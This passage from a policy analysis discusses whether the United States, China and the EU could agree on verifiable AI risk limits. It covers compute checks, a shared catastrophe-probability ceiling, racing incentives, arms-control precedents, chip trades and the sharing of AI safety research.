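or a little over three years. A country could therefore hide a small cluster and still have trouble training a frontier model on it. Better algorithms weaken this check every year, because developers can get the same abilities from less computation.

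### A common probability of harm

A shared numerical limit, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, would come closest to what people mean by a risk ceiling. None of the three has accepted one for AI, though the EU's Code allows developers to estimate risk numerically.

To set a shared ceiling, the governments would need to agree on how to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, divide the permitted risk among American, Chinese and European companies, and tell their citizens how large a chance of mass death they had accepted. Elected politicians may prefer words like "unacceptable" because they don't want to tell citizens that number.

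It would also be very hard to tell whether anyone was complying. Suppose the limit for each country is 1 in 10,000 a year, and one country secretly runs a risk of 1 in 100. The chance that it gets through ten years without a catastrophe is

0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

compared with about 0.999 for a country that respects the limit. A country that exceeded the limit a hundredfold would therefore look innocent nine times out of ten. Inspectors would have to examine its risk models instead, and those rest on expert judgement that a government could bend.

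Governments could still privately use a probability to justify a threshold. European experts might think a 25% limit on novices' success keeps the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, while Chinese experts might think it keeps the risk below 1 in 50,000. Both sides could sign an agreement setting that limit.

### Would competition break any limit?

The most serious objection is that if one country holds back a model, the other can pull ahead, so each has a reason to cheat and to expect the other to cheat. This objection applies to every agreement that requires countries to give something up. Bessent made this argument on 8 September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump told reporters that month that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News.

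How strong the objection is depends on how dangerous the model is. Suppose officials in both countries think a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as falling behind the other country, and that getting ahead is as good as falling behind is bad. Releasing a dangerous model then pays only if it adds less than 1 in 1,000 to the chance of catastrophe:

- **If the model adds 1 in 200,** each country should hold it back even if the other releases one, so a limit is stable without any trust.
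- **If it adds 1 in 5,000,** each country does better by releasing, whatever the other does. But if both release, neither gains a lead and both face twice the added risk. Both would prefer a limit, and both would be tempted to break it.

Bessent's argument holds for the model that adds a risk of 1 in 5,000, but not for the one that adds 1 in 200. Unfortunately, leaders will act on the risk they believe a model adds. Trump has dismissed existential fears about AI, so he may consider the risk from almost every model low enough to justify racing.

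The Center for American Progress replies that the United States and China don't need to trust each other, because self-interest is enough if both understand how severe the danger is. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party cares most about staying in power, and that nationwide chaos caused by an AI would threaten its rule. It suspects that the party worries more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors than about Chinese developers. That would explain why China wants to talk about limits, but it gives China more reason to want them for American companies than to accept them for its own.

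The think tank also notes that Bessent based his refusal on the assumption that China won't cooperate. If China did cooperate, he might change his mind, or he might find another reason to refuse. Some of the competing AI companies want a limit. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the American government to support international efforts to slow the automation of AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it.

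MacCarthy and Schonander avoid the problem by asking for no concessions. They think each country should do what it considers sensible and share what it learns, without making its restraint conditional on the other's. Nobody can cheat on such an agreement, but it can't help with the model that adds 1 in 5,000 to the risk, where each country would hold back only if the other did too.

For models like that, supporters of cooperation can point to arms control. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear limits during the Cold War. The two countries were at least as hostile then as the United States and China are now. The record is mixed, since the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021. But it shows that rivals can keep an inspected agreement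 going for years, and even a few years could matter for AI.

Another reply is to offer China something in return for holding back, most obviously chips. Fudan University calls chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity. But they may be a weaker inducement than they seem. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best American chip they can buy under licence, because China is building its own industry. According to Fudan University, the Chinese also fear tampering and object to a condition that gives the American government a share of the revenue. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose such a trade and want export controls kept out of the talks. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who favours tighter controls and thinks the two countries could still cooperate on safety.

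Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, observed in September that the Chinese government had yet to set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, which left the United States to propose many of the topics. A specific Chinese proposal, even a modest one, would test Bessent's claim better than another statement about human control.

Each country could take a few useful steps without the other's cooperation. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their latest research on keeping AI under control. It argues that the United States might gain by publishing even if China didn't, because Chinese developers could build the methods into open models that people use everywhere. Bucknall and colleagues caution that some safety methods also make models more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them both better behaved and more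 useful. A government could be fairly free in publishing methods for detecting deception or containing a model during tests, but review more carefully any method that would also help a rival build a stronger model.
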